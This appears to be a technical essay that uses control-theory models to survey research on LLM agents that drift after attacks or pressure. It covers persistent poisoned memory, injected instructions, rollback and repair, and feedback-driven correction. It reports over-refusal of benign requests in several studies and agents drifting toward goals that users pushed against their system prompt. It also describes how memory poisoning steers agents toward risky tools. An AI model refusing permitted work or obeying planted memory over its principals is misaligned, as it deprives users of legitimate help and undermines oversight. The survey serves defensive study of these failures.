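*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) studies superseded text with no attacker involved. A log or conversation sets a value, such as a meal preference, and later changes it, but the old value stays in the text. When asked for the current value after 256 old ones, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right. Newer models therefore seem to handle simple updates, but they did much worse on logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, where each step depends on earlier ones.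 GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. When given a snapshot of the current state instead of the log, both answered all 40 correctly.

The contrast resembles the one between Shnaidman's resets and reconstructions, but the snapshot also meant that the models didn't have to do a long calculation, so the old text explains only part of the difference. Nine of Opus 4.8's failures were responses that ran out of space before giving an answer.

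Guo and colleagues also propose a mechanism, which they tested mainly on small open models. A model answers by giving weight, called attention, to earlier parts of its context, and old values take some of that weight from the current one. In their simplified one-layer model, the chance of copying a value equals its share of the attention. If three statements of an old value and one of the new value match the question equally well, the new value gets a quarter of the attention. To get half, its statement would need three times the weight of each old one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the old values' share was 19 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. However, a simple classifier could usually still identify the current value from the model's internal state.

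If false claims compete in the same way, that would explain why one retraction does so little against three messages of pressure. The position of the old text also matters. When Guo and colleagues moved a mention of an old preference closer to the question, while still marking it as out of date, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old answers rose from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position. If a harness's latest warning quotes an attacker's claim and tells the model to ignore it, the warning may put the claim where it does the most harm to a weaker model.

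## Does an agent's record of its own errors act like windup?

An attacked agent's context also contains what it said and did under the attacker's influence, such as the wrong answers it gave or the shares it bought. This record is a little like the error sum in windup, which grows while the actuator is at its limit and then makes the controller over-correct. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends mainly on which way the agent errs after the attack.

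### Windup in numbers

In this example, the one-variable model has a carry-over of 0.6. An attack of strength 0.5 acts in every turn from 0 to 9 and then stops. The controller uses only integral action, so it computes a correction of 0.2 times the sum of all deviations so far. The actuator can deliver at most 0.3 in either direction.

| Turn | Deviation | Sum of deviations | Correction requested | Correction delivered |
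|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.88 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 5.64 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 5.65 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| 12 | −0.30 | 5.35 | 1.07 | 0.30 |
| 15 | −0.65 | 3.63 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 19 | −0.74 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 0.07 | −0.37 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The correction reaches its limit in turn 3. From then on the attack exceeds it by 0.2 per turn, so the deviation settles near 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A sum of 1.5 is enough to produce the strongest correction, but the sum keeps growing by about 0.5 per turn.

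When the attack stops, the correction brings the deviation almost to zero in turn 11. The correction should then shrink, but the controller's summed error still produces a command nearly four times what the actuator can deliver. The correction therefore continues at full strength and drives the deviation down to −0.74 in turn 19. Only errors in the opposite direction can shrink the sum, and the deviation doesn't stay within 0.05 of the baseline until turn 29. Without any controller, the deviation would have reached 1.24 during the attack but fallen below 0.05 by turn 17.

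Overshoot can occur without windup. An actuator with no limit would have cancelled the attack by turn 7, and when the attack ended, the leftover correction would have driven the deviation to −0.76. A much longer attack would not have made this overshoot worse, because the sum stops growing once the deviation settles at zero. With the limited actuator, the sum grows for as long as the attack lasts, so the deviation stays below zero for 12 turns after the ten-turn attack and for 18 turns after a 20-turn attack.

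The simplest remedy is to cap the sum at 1.5. The cap doesn't weaken the correction during the attack, because the actuator is already at its limit. It reduces the overshoot from −0.74 to −0.42, and the deviation stays within 0.05 from turn 23 onward.

*Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (Mishra, Wu and Xu, 2026) uses a more gradual method called back-calculation, which reduces the sum in proportion to the gap between the correction the controller calculates and the one the actuator delivers. In the example, if back-calculation removes half of the excess above 1.5 each turn, the sum stays near 2.5 during the attack and the overshoot is −0.48. In simulations by Lawrence and colleagues, stronger back-calculation returned the controller to its working range sooner.

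If an agent's record of its own errors acts like windup, the agent should therefore err in the opposite direction after an attack. A trading agent that stakeholders have pushed into buying green shares should end up holding fewer of them than if nobody had pushed it. A model that a user has persuaded to accept a false claim should start rejecting true claims.

### Drift without any errors to add up

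*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the trading game, also tested what happens when an agent has to change course without an attack. Its four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, are now very old, but the design is still useful. The system prompt gave the agent a long-term goal of cutting emissions but told it to maximise profit first, until it met a set condition, such as the fund reaching a certain size. The agent then had to notice that it had met the condition and switch to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, and the researchers scored the ten steps that followed.

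They scored two kinds of drift. Drift through action means buying shares that serve the old goal, or failing to use the budget for the new one. Drift through inaction means failing to sell the shares left over from the first phase. If an agent without that first phase ends up with 10% of its portfolio in high-emission shares and the tested agent ends up with 50%, the tested agent's inaction score is 0.4.

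All four models drifted more after a longer first phase, and inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares but kept more and more of the old ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, even with more than 90,000 tokens of history, but in the hardest conditions it also kept some old holdings.

This is hard to explain as windup. The agent was supposed to maximise profit in the first phase, and Arike and colleagues made sure that it did, so a controller that adds up its errors would have started the second phase with a sum of zero, however long the first phase had lasted. But longer first phases produced more drift, so past behaviour can persist even if it was correct at the time.

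The researchers then tested whether the record's length caused the drift, since a longer first phase puts more text between the system prompt and the agent's next decision. They replaced the whole phase with a user message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than with the real history, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction scores, so length alone explains little of the effect.

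The other possibility was that the models were imitating their own earlier turns. To test this, the researchers kept the user messages but replaced each of the agent's turns with a sentence of random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these nonsense turns in the record. Models that had drifted more in the original test also tended to do worse in this one.

Arike and colleagues call this only suggestive, because most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The test also measures something slightly different from goal drift, because an agent that copies nonsense can't call its tools and so gets the maximum score without pursuing the wrong goal. The result does show that a record can pull an agent off course without containing any argument for the wrong goal.

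### Inheriting somebody else's record

Menon and colleagues repeated the goal-switching test with models from 2025 but reversed the two goals, so the agent first cut emissions and then returned to pursuing profit. In the harder version, GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten more steps, then a newer model took over for ten steps. Arike and colleagues had scored the portfolio cumulatively, but Menon and colleagues scored it at each step, so an agent that repaired its portfolio could return to a drift of zero.

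When the first phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently did so within the ten steps. When it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others named the right goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable shares, but they didn't sell the green shares they had inherited.

Suppose a fund holds only green shares and receives new money each quarter worth a tenth of the original portfolio. If the agent invests all of the new money in profitable shares and sells nothing, half of the fund is still green after ten quarters, assuming prices don't change. The drift score is then 0.5, even though all ten purchases were correct.

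In control terms, this deviation has accumulated in the plant (the portfolio), not in the controller (the agent). Purchases accumulate in the portfolio until someone sells them, so the agent's new decisions can return to the baseline long before its holdings do. An evaluator would report a recovery from the new purchases alone, but might conclude from the portfolio alone that the agent was still pursuing the wrong goal.

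Unclear instructions, rather than drift, may explain some of the unsold shares, but they don't explain most of them. Menon and colleagues also ran the simpler test, in which a newer model takes over after 30 steps of pressure, with and without a sentence saying that the budget to be used included the shares already held. GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the profit goal only when the sentence was included, so the instructions may otherwise have left unclear that it was supposed to sell. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all with the sentence, and the goal-switching runs already included it.

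Agents recovered much better in a second environment, a simulated emergency room in which they had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and patient deaths pushed them to go by medical need instead. The goal is unpleasant, but departures from it are easy to count. The drift score was the share of possible misorderings that occurred in the queue. When agents were given a record of GPT-4o-mini drifting under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

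Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They also mention the models' own values and the length of the record. It may also matter that patients leave the queue and the agent can reorder those who remain, whereas a bad purchase stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. Five runs per experiment are too few to separate these explanations.

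A further test makes it less likely that inherited drift is just a matter of obeying the user over the system prompt. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so next most often. Yet Qwen3-235B was among the models that drifted most after inheriting a bad record, continuing the behaviour it found in its own history.

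### Errors that lead to more errors

In the trading game, the record and the portfolio change together. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the effect of the record in a much simpler task. They gave a model a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

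They then rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an old mistake forward didn't lower the score.

Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also did worse when their history contained errors. With an error-free history they were almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text did not explain the drop. Larger models were no less susceptible than smaller ones.

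Prompting models to reason step by step before each answer did not remove the effect, but Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did not show it. They were about as accurate at turn 100 with a history full of wrong answers as with a clean one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue whatever text they are given. They also suggest that the models may reason about each turn afresh because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

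Keeping only the most recent turns in the context considerably improved the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, a model without a thinking mode. This works because the task requires only the latest total. In the trading game, an agent that forgot its earlier turns might also forget why it had bought something.

The same pattern may occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read another group's annotations of failed runs and estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, looked like self-conditioning. They estimated 33% for an online shopping task and 48% for simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough because nobody reran the failed attempts with the errors removed. Without those reruns, an agent may have repeated a mistake because the task was hard rather than because the mistake was in its record.

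Thinking mode seems to protect agents less fully in the trading game than in the running-total task. Menon and colleagues found that reasoning models resisted GPT-4o-mini's record better than others, but the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised the right goal but failed to pursue it. This may be because the running total needs only one correct addition per turn, while an agent with a drifted portfolio must also undo earlier decisions.

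### The sign is wrong for windup

In all of these experiments, past behaviour makes more of the same behaviour likely. Windup has the opposite effect, because a controller *subtracts* its accumulated errors. If an agent's record adds to the deviation instead, the model becomes

x(t+1) = 0.6·x(t) + 0.05·(sum of the deviations in the record)

Suppose one shock of size 1 hits this agent and no further attack follows. Over successive turns, the deviation is 1, 0.65, 0.47, 0.39, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.38, and it then keeps growing until it reaches some limit that the equation leaves out. This is positive feedback, because each error enters the record and the record produces more errors. If the harness keeps only the last two turns, the deviation falls below 0.05 after nine turns. Positive feedback fits both the self-conditioning result and the benefit of a shorter window.

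The trading studies are weaker evidence against windup than they seem, because their scores could not register an overshoot. Arike and colleagues set the score to zero whenever an agent leaned further towards its assigned goal than the baseline did. Menon and colleagues' score runs from 0 for perfect adherence to 1 for complete drift, so it has no values for over-correction either. The studies show that many agents stay off course in the same direction, but they can't rule out that some agents overshoot their baseline.

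A numerical record can be too high or too low. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, process a ledger one entry at a time and number each line. In ordinary runs, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In 20 further runs, at step 100 or later, Serval changed the number in one of the model's own lines to 10 more than the true value. In all 20, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later.

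The error neither faded nor changed sign, as expected with a carry-over of 1 and no correction. When Serval instead stated the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps, and none had overshot when Serval checked them. This doesn't rule out windup in other agents, because the reminder gave the right value directly and did not grow stronger as errors accumulated, so there was no sum that could wind up.

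The task also required the model to build each number on the last, so it is unsurprising that the error persisted. The result is useful mainly because the record contained about 100 correct lines and only one wrong one. If the model had weighed all the lines equally, the wrong one should hardly have mattered, but for a counter the latest value matters most.

### In-context learning as the simpler explanation

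Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Developers use it when they show a model a few solved problems before giving it a new one. An agent's history is also a series of examples, each pairing a situation with a response. If the agent pursued the wrong goal in most of them, it will most likely pursue that goal in its next response too.

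Sinha and colleagues suggest that in-context learning and self-conditioning both arise because the model produces the most likely continuation of its context. Larger models are generally better at this, which would explain why size alone doesn't protect them from self-conditioning.

In-context learning doesn't compete with the idea of positive feedback. It gives a reason to expect positive feedback, whereas the control term only describes the direction of the effect. It does compete with windup, and several tests could separate the two:

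| Test | Windup predicts | In-context learning predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the attack and measure errors in both directions | The deviation changes sign | The deviation keeps its sign | It kept its sign in Serval's ledger, without an attacker |
| Change the goal after a long record of correct behaviour | No carry-over, because no errors have accumulated | More of the old behaviour after a longer record | More drift after longer first phases |
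| Insert errors that cancel out, such as +10 and −10 | Little effect, because their sum is zero | More errors follow | No direct test |

Shortening the record reduces drift, but this doesn't distinguish imitation from windup. A shorter record gives the model fewer bad examples to imitate, but it would also give an error-summing controller fewer errors to add up. A newer model can inherit GPT-4o-mini's drift, but this isn't decisive either, because a controller that computed its sum from the transcript would inherit the sum. However, that controller would then push the portfolio back towards profit, and Qwen3-235B did the reverse.

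In-context learning less easily explains why some agents bought the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones. If they had been copying GPT-4o-mini, they should have kept buying green shares too. Perhaps the record contained many purchases and few sales, so they learned to buy but not to sell. Or these models may have been worse at planning a full reorganisation of the portfolio than at choosing one good share.

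Nobody has yet tested the effects of the record and the holdings separately in the trading game, although the experiment would be straightforward. One group of agents would read GPT-4o-mini's drifted history but start with a portfolio that suited the assigned goal. Another would read a clean history but start with the drifted portfolio. The first group should start buying the wrong shares if imitation is the main cause, and the second should fail to sell them if the main problem is undoing old decisions.

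Editing the transcript would help the first group, but the second would need a tool or an instruction for clearing old positions. The evidence so far suggests that many agents would need both.

### Would over-correction show up as refusal?

Real windup in an attacked agent would probably look like excessive caution. After being tricked, the agent would refuse harmless requests, distrust accurate search results or ask for confirmation of routine steps more often than before. No published study seems to have tested this directly by attacking an agent, ending the attack and comparing its later refusals with those of an identical agent that was never attacked. Two studies from 2026 measured related effects.

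In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked nine commercial models to name the institution of a given kind that, in their opinion, best fitted a serious accusation. The models sometimes answered and sometimes refused. In one condition, they first received an extreme request on an unrelated topic, which they nearly always declined. Five of the nine then answered the ordinary question at least 11.8 percentage points less often than when asked it directly.

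A harmless factual question beforehand also lowered the answer rate, by 3.7 to 34.5 points across all nine models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, answered 24.7% of the time when asked directly, 1.7% after refusing a more extreme version of the same question, and 0.7% after answering a harmless question on the topic. Most of the drop after a refusal therefore can't be due to lingering suspicion from the refusal.

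Some models, by contrast, answered more often after refusing a request. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the questions when asked directly and 65.8% after it had refused the more extreme version. Even refusing an unrelated request raised its rate by 16.8 percentage points. If models generally grew more suspicious with each bad request, their results would not differ this much. The models also declined most of the opening requests, so they usually had no deviation to over-correct.

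The other study examined whether excessive caution goes away. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, gave 14 models 398 questions that sounded harmful but had an innocent purpose. In a typical case, a user asked how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and later explained that it was for a marketing course. The researchers listed the harmless information each user needed and measured how much of it the model provided.

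In the first reply, the models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of this information. When at least one later message made the innocent purpose clear, the total for the whole conversation rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%. When users only complained, rephrased the question or stalled, it reached between 15.3% and 49.6%. Even this smaller rise overstates how far caution faded by itself, because the total counted an item if it appeared in any reply and so could not fall. Replies to complaints contained less of the needed information than a model's average reply.

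A wound-up controller stops over-correcting once enough errors in the opposite direction have brought its sum down. These models mostly stayed cautious until someone gave them a reason not to be, so their refusals look more like another behaviour that carries over from turn to turn than like windup. The study included no attacks, so it can't show how a model behaves after one.

Reducing the caution also led to more harmful replies. When users explained themselves, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. An evaluator who counted only unnecessary refusals would miss this increase.

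True windup is easier to imagine in a harness than in the model itself. Suppose a harness counts suspicious messages and issues stricter warnings as the count rises. Once it reaches its strictest warning, the count may keep growing even though the response can't get any stronger. If only a run of harmless messages can lower the count, the agent will stay under the strictest warning long after the attack ends, and longer attacks will lengthen the delay. Capping the count at the level that triggers the strictest warning would prevent most of this delay.

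An evaluator who found such an agent refusing harmless requests would still have to rule out in-context learning, because the model could be imitating the many refusals in its record. To check, the evaluator could delete the refusals from the context and leave the count alone. This should restore normal behaviour if the model is imitating them, but if the count is responsible, the agent will keep refusing until someone resets the count.

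## What remains after the deviation is written to memory or to files?

Deleting the conversation returned Shnaidman's chat models to their baseline, but those models could not store anything outside it. An agent may have saved a note about the user, written itself a rule for future tasks or changed a file. Its next conversation starts with an empty transcript, but then the harness loads the note or the agent opens the file.

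### A state that the conversation cannot reach

We can add a second variable to the model for what the agent has stored:

x(t+1) = 0.6·x(t) + 0.2·r(t)·m(t) − u(t)

m(t+1) = m(t)

Here m is 1 if the memory contains a harmful entry and 0 if it doesn't, and r is 1 in the turns when the harness retrieves that entry. Engineers would call m a slow state because it changes much more slowly than x. In this example, m doesn't change until someone edits the memory.

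If the harness retrieves the entry every turn, the entry acts as a constant push and the deviation x settles at 0.5. A correction of u = 0.2 per turn cancels the push, so the deviation fades. But when the user opens a new conversation without the correction, x starts at 0 and climbs back towards 0.5, because the correction appears only in the first equation and never changed m.

*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents built on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study took 36 tools from each of two agent frameworks and gave every tool a safe and a risky variant. When the memory contained one harmful entry, the agents chose the risky variant in 97 to 100% of trials, even though the harness had cleared the conversation. They never chose it when the memory had no entry or a harmless one. The effect lasted more than 30 rounds, and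 adding 100 harmless entries barely weakened it.

Textual corrections failed in every setting. After the agent deviated, the researchers told it what to do instead, but the deviation returned whenever a later task retrieved the stored entry. This is worse than predicted by the equation, because the test took place within a single session and the correction was presumably still in the context when the agent relapsed. The retrieved entry seems to have outweighed it. The default system prompt instructed agents to prioritize stored preferences, which may have contributed. But in a related test without that instruction, the rate of risky choices fell only to 94% for two models and not at all for the third.

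An agent can also write the harmful entry itself. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave misleading experience to agents that draw general lessons from their past tasks. The resulting lessons still affected the agents after 50 benign queries, with a success rate of up to 72% in the tool domain. This was about the same as in their main test of GPT-4o agents, so the effect had hardly faded. Most of the harm in the tool domain was wasted steps, with the average per task rising from 1.2 to 2.9. The lessons were much weaker when the agent had reflected on a mixture of misleading and ordinary cases.

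Ordinary memory injections faded quickly in the same study, which seems to conflict with what Xu and colleagues found. Possibly the stored text stays the same but the harness retrieves it less often. New entries compete with old ones for a place in the context, so r falls towards zero for an entry that suits few tasks, while the harness keeps retrieving a rule that seems to apply to every task.

### Observability

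A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some finite period are enough to work out its internal state. While r is 0, an agent with m = 1 behaves exactly like one with m = 0, so a feedback controller that measures only behaviour can neither detect nor correct the stored entry. Wiping the memory on a schedule would remove the entry without a sensor, but it would also destroy everything useful in the memory.

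Inspecting the store directly makes m observable, but only if the result reaches whatever acts on it. Many memory systems keep outdated facts and mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five such systems with revoked company policies and their replacements. No attacker was involved. Two systems returned both the revoked and current policies and ranked the revoked one first, although one did so only after the researchers switched off its default filter.

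The agent received the text of both policies but not the mark showing that the old one was superseded. Across nine models and 1,620 trials, it took the unsafe action allowed by the old policy in 43.1% of trials. Telling the agent to disregard superseded facts lowered this rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which fact was superseded. Filtering out the marked entries during retrieval lowered it to zero.

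Some of an agent's state is stored outside the text. To save computation, the server that runs a model keeps intermediate results for text the model has already read in a store called the KV cache. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) examines agents that abandon a line of work and return to an earlier point. In its experiments, a model received the same text with either a cache left over from the abandoned work or a freshly built one, and the leftover cache changed the model's later actions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this happened in 25 of 63 audited cases, and that rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. An investigator who read the whole transcript would have found nothing wrong, and an evaluator who saved only the text would have lost part of the agent's state.

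Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness log every transfer between the agent's context, session history, long-term memory and environment, along with where the content came from and how far to trust it. They planted faults in 120 runs and tried to find the step where each fault had entered. With these logs they found the step in 98.3% of runs, compared with 10.8% and 16.7% for two ordinary kinds of log. Without the record of where content came from, the figure fell to 48.3%. They designed the logs to capture the kinds of fault they planted, so other kinds would probably be harder to trace.

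### Tracing and revoking what came from a bad source

Removing the original source is rarely enough, because the agent may already have stored a summary of it and derived a rule from that summary. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) invalidated source entries in six existing memory systems and found that between 69.8 and 94.3% of the affected entries remained usable.

Their own method follows recorded links from the source to everything derived from it, and withdraws all of it before repairing anything. With complete records, this leaves no affected entry in use, which is true by construction. Incomplete records do disproportionate damage:

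| Links missing from the records | Affected entries still usable |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

These figures are close to what we would get if tracing an entry to its source required 19 intact links. With 1% of links missing, for example, the chance that at least one of the 19 is missing is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. Real chains may be shorter, but a single missing link near the source can hide everything derived after it. *MemTX* (2026) describes a similar repair method and acknowledges the same limit, that unrecorded derivations are never repaired.

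### Replaying the affected writes

Revoking everything derived from a source also discards useful memories. Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, describes a repair that tries to restore them:

1. Starting from the suspect source, trace every stored entry that descends from it.
2. Revoke those entries.
3. Run the affected memory writes again, using only clean inputs.
4. If the inputs to a write cannot be cleaned, restore a checkpoint from before the attack and replay everything that came after it.

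Uyar tested this on eight chains of tasks, each with an attack, a session of ordinary work, a repair and two follow-up sessions. The follow-ups checked whether the attack still worked and whether the agent still remembered useful facts. For attacks with explicit instructions, the results were as follows:

| Repair | Attack still works | Useful facts retained | Model calls, separate entries | Model calls, running summary |
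|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the source, reset everything or revoke only | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Full rollback | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

The agent needed eight calls even without a repair, presumably for the follow-up sessions. Selective replay therefore seems to have added about one call, and full rollback about nine. When the agent kept its memory as one running summary, selective replay saved no calls because the method always fell back to full rollback.

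These tests used a fixed program in place of a language model. Uyar also ran two of the tasks three times each with a small real model, Qwen2.5 14B. The attack still worked in all six runs without a repair and in none of the six with selective replay. This result is encouraging, but it rests on very little data. A stealthier kind of attack hardly persisted even without a repair, so the study provides little evidence about it.

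Uyar also proves that the repaired memory is independent of the bad source under four conditions. All influence between sessions must pass through the logged entries, the log must be complete, the list of suspected sources must include every bad one, and replaying a write with the same inputs must give the same result. Language models often violate the last condition. The third is the most demanding because someone must already have found the source of the attack.

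*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that someone has already identified the faulty memories. Its method keeps a conclusion derived from a faulty memory if it also has independent support, and replays only the steps that affect the final answer. On 150 tasks in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o, the method corrected the answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to redo.

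But recovery has to last. When the researchers asked the same question again with the repaired memory, the error recurred in 26.6% of the cases that their method had corrected, compared with 12.1% for the language-model judge. A version of their method that replayed nearly everything did better than both:

| Repair | Corrected at first | Still correct when asked again | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
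| Selective replay | 128 of 150 | 94 of 150 | 5.7 |
| Language-model judge | 116 of 150 | 102 of 150 | 9.8 |
| Replay of nearly everything | 126 of 150 | 117 of 150 | 24.0 |

Selective replay was the worst of the three at producing a lasting return, though it also used the fewest resources. Most of its relapses involved outdated facts rather than planted ones. On another 50 cases that contained only poisoned memories, it produced 32 lasting corrections, compared with 12 for the judge. Neither test provides much evidence about cleaning up derived memories. In the first, the method examined 143 of them, found independent support for 141, and quarantined none.

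### Finding the source

When nobody knows which entry is bad, a harness can delete everything that came from untrusted sources. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven repair procedures with 30 harmful entries. The score rewarded removing the harmful entries, keeping the useful ones and preventing the harmful ones from coming back. Deleting by source scored 0.64, the best result, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. The harmful entries read like plausible facts, so their wording contained little to detect. Deleting by source could still miss a harmful lesson that the agent wrote itself if the harness labels the agent's own notes as trusted.

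*MemAudit* (2026) instead starts from an agent's misbehavior. It estimates how much each memory contributed and how poorly it fits with the others, then ranks the suspect memories for removal. It substantially reduced attack success in two settings without being told which entries were poisoned. An adaptation by Wang, Yu and colleagues did much worse, removing only 31% of the faulty memories even though it could use signals from the answer key. The adaptation may not represent the original method fairly, but the result suggests that assuming the source is known leaves out much of the difficulty.

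Another approach is to expose the hidden state. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes DREAM, which weakly probes an agent's memory to reveal poisoned entries and then reduces their influence. In control terms, the probe is a test input that sets r to 1 before a real task does.

### Undoing what the agent did to its environment

Restoring an agent's memory does not recall an email or reverse a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, reports that only 27 of 435 works provide any rollback mechanism. Some of the newer mechanisms also handle changes outside memory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentRewind, which saves the agent's context together with a controlled environment, and Planarian, which also records an action that would compensate for each remote change. AgentRewind works only in an environment it can save and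 restore, and Planarian cannot undo the harm if no compensating action exists, as with a published password, or if the action fails.

Choosing between rollback and repair requires knowing what the agent changed. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, trained a small model to work this out after the fact. It starts at the step that another system flagged as the likely start of the drift and works backwards, judging whether each step served the task. For each step that didn't, it lists the changes the agent made and uses the tools' documentation to sort them into reversible and irreversible. It stops after several consecutive steps that did serve the task. The system then rolls back the conversation if the agent only read things, and hands the case to a person if the agent changed anything, even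 reversibly.

A test of the rollback used GPT-4o as the agent on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. The agent achieved 35.3% of the task goals when undisturbed, none after an injected instruction, and 27.5% after an injected instruction with the recovery system in place.

Rollback alone is not enough if the malicious text is still in the agent's mailbox, because the restarted agent will read it again. In that case, the recovery system also warns the agent. With both measures, GPT-4o achieved 35.0% of the goals, compared with 42.5% when undisturbed, but the weaker GPT-4o-mini achieved only 7.5%, compared with 20.0%.

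In all of these recovery tests, the agent only read things while it drifted. The researchers tested the sorting of changes separately, with another language model grading the answers, and training raised the average grade only from 0.72 to 0.78 out of 1. Even that improvement is uncertain, because they suspect that a general-purpose grader can't reliably tell whether a tool really offers a way to undo a change.

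## When does telling an agent about its error correct it?

Even when an agent's memory and files are clean, someone may still have to bring its behaviour back to the assigned goal. The easiest way is to tell the agent what it did wrong. In the one-variable model, such a message is a correction u = kx. It works only if the message describes the deviation x correctly and the agent responds with a suitable gain k. When a correction fails, it is often hard to know whether the message was wrong or the agent didn't respond to it.

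### Exact feedback

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed this doubt by ensuring that the feedback was always correct. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check. Exact-length tasks set a word count and a few required words or phrases. Lexical tasks required particular words, sometimes in a set position or at the end of a sentence. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times.

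There were 480 tasks of each kind. A selection of the results shows how much the models differed:

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, after eight revisions | Average over all three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 69.0% |
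| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 17.4% |

Exact feedback alone was almost enough to correct GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both usually missed the word count at first, but had met it in more than 90% of tasks by the fourth revision. The other models were more likely to stay off course.

Size and age don't explain the differences well, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, did better than Qwen3.7 Plus. The first drafts don't explain them well either. When Jiang and colleagues had Llama and three other small models revise the same drafts, Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than the others'. For example, Llama succeeded on 85.4% of the drafts by GLM-4 9B, while GLM-4 9B itself succeeded on 8.3%.

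Older models also failed to make full use of good feedback on reasoning problems. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) let models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet retry each question up to ten times. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing it. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below what the feedback should have made possible. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% short of that level. On multiple-choice questions, some models kept choosing the same option after being told it was wrong.

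### Measuring the loop gain

Engineers can measure a system's gain by feeding in a known error and recording the response. Jiang and colleagues did this with ten models. They kept each draft fixed and changed only its target length, so that the requested change was an increase or decrease of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. They then plotted the median actual change in length against the requested change. The gain k is the actual change divided by the requested change.

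A draft keeps its length until someone edits it, so the carry-over is 1 without a correction and 1 − k with one. If a draft is 20 words too long, different gains would have the following effects (ignoring that words come whole):

| Response | Gain k | Error in words, revision by revision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact correction | 1 | 20, 0 |
| Under-correction | 0.5 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 |
| Over-correction | 1.5 | 20, −10, 5, −2.5 |
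| No response | 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |

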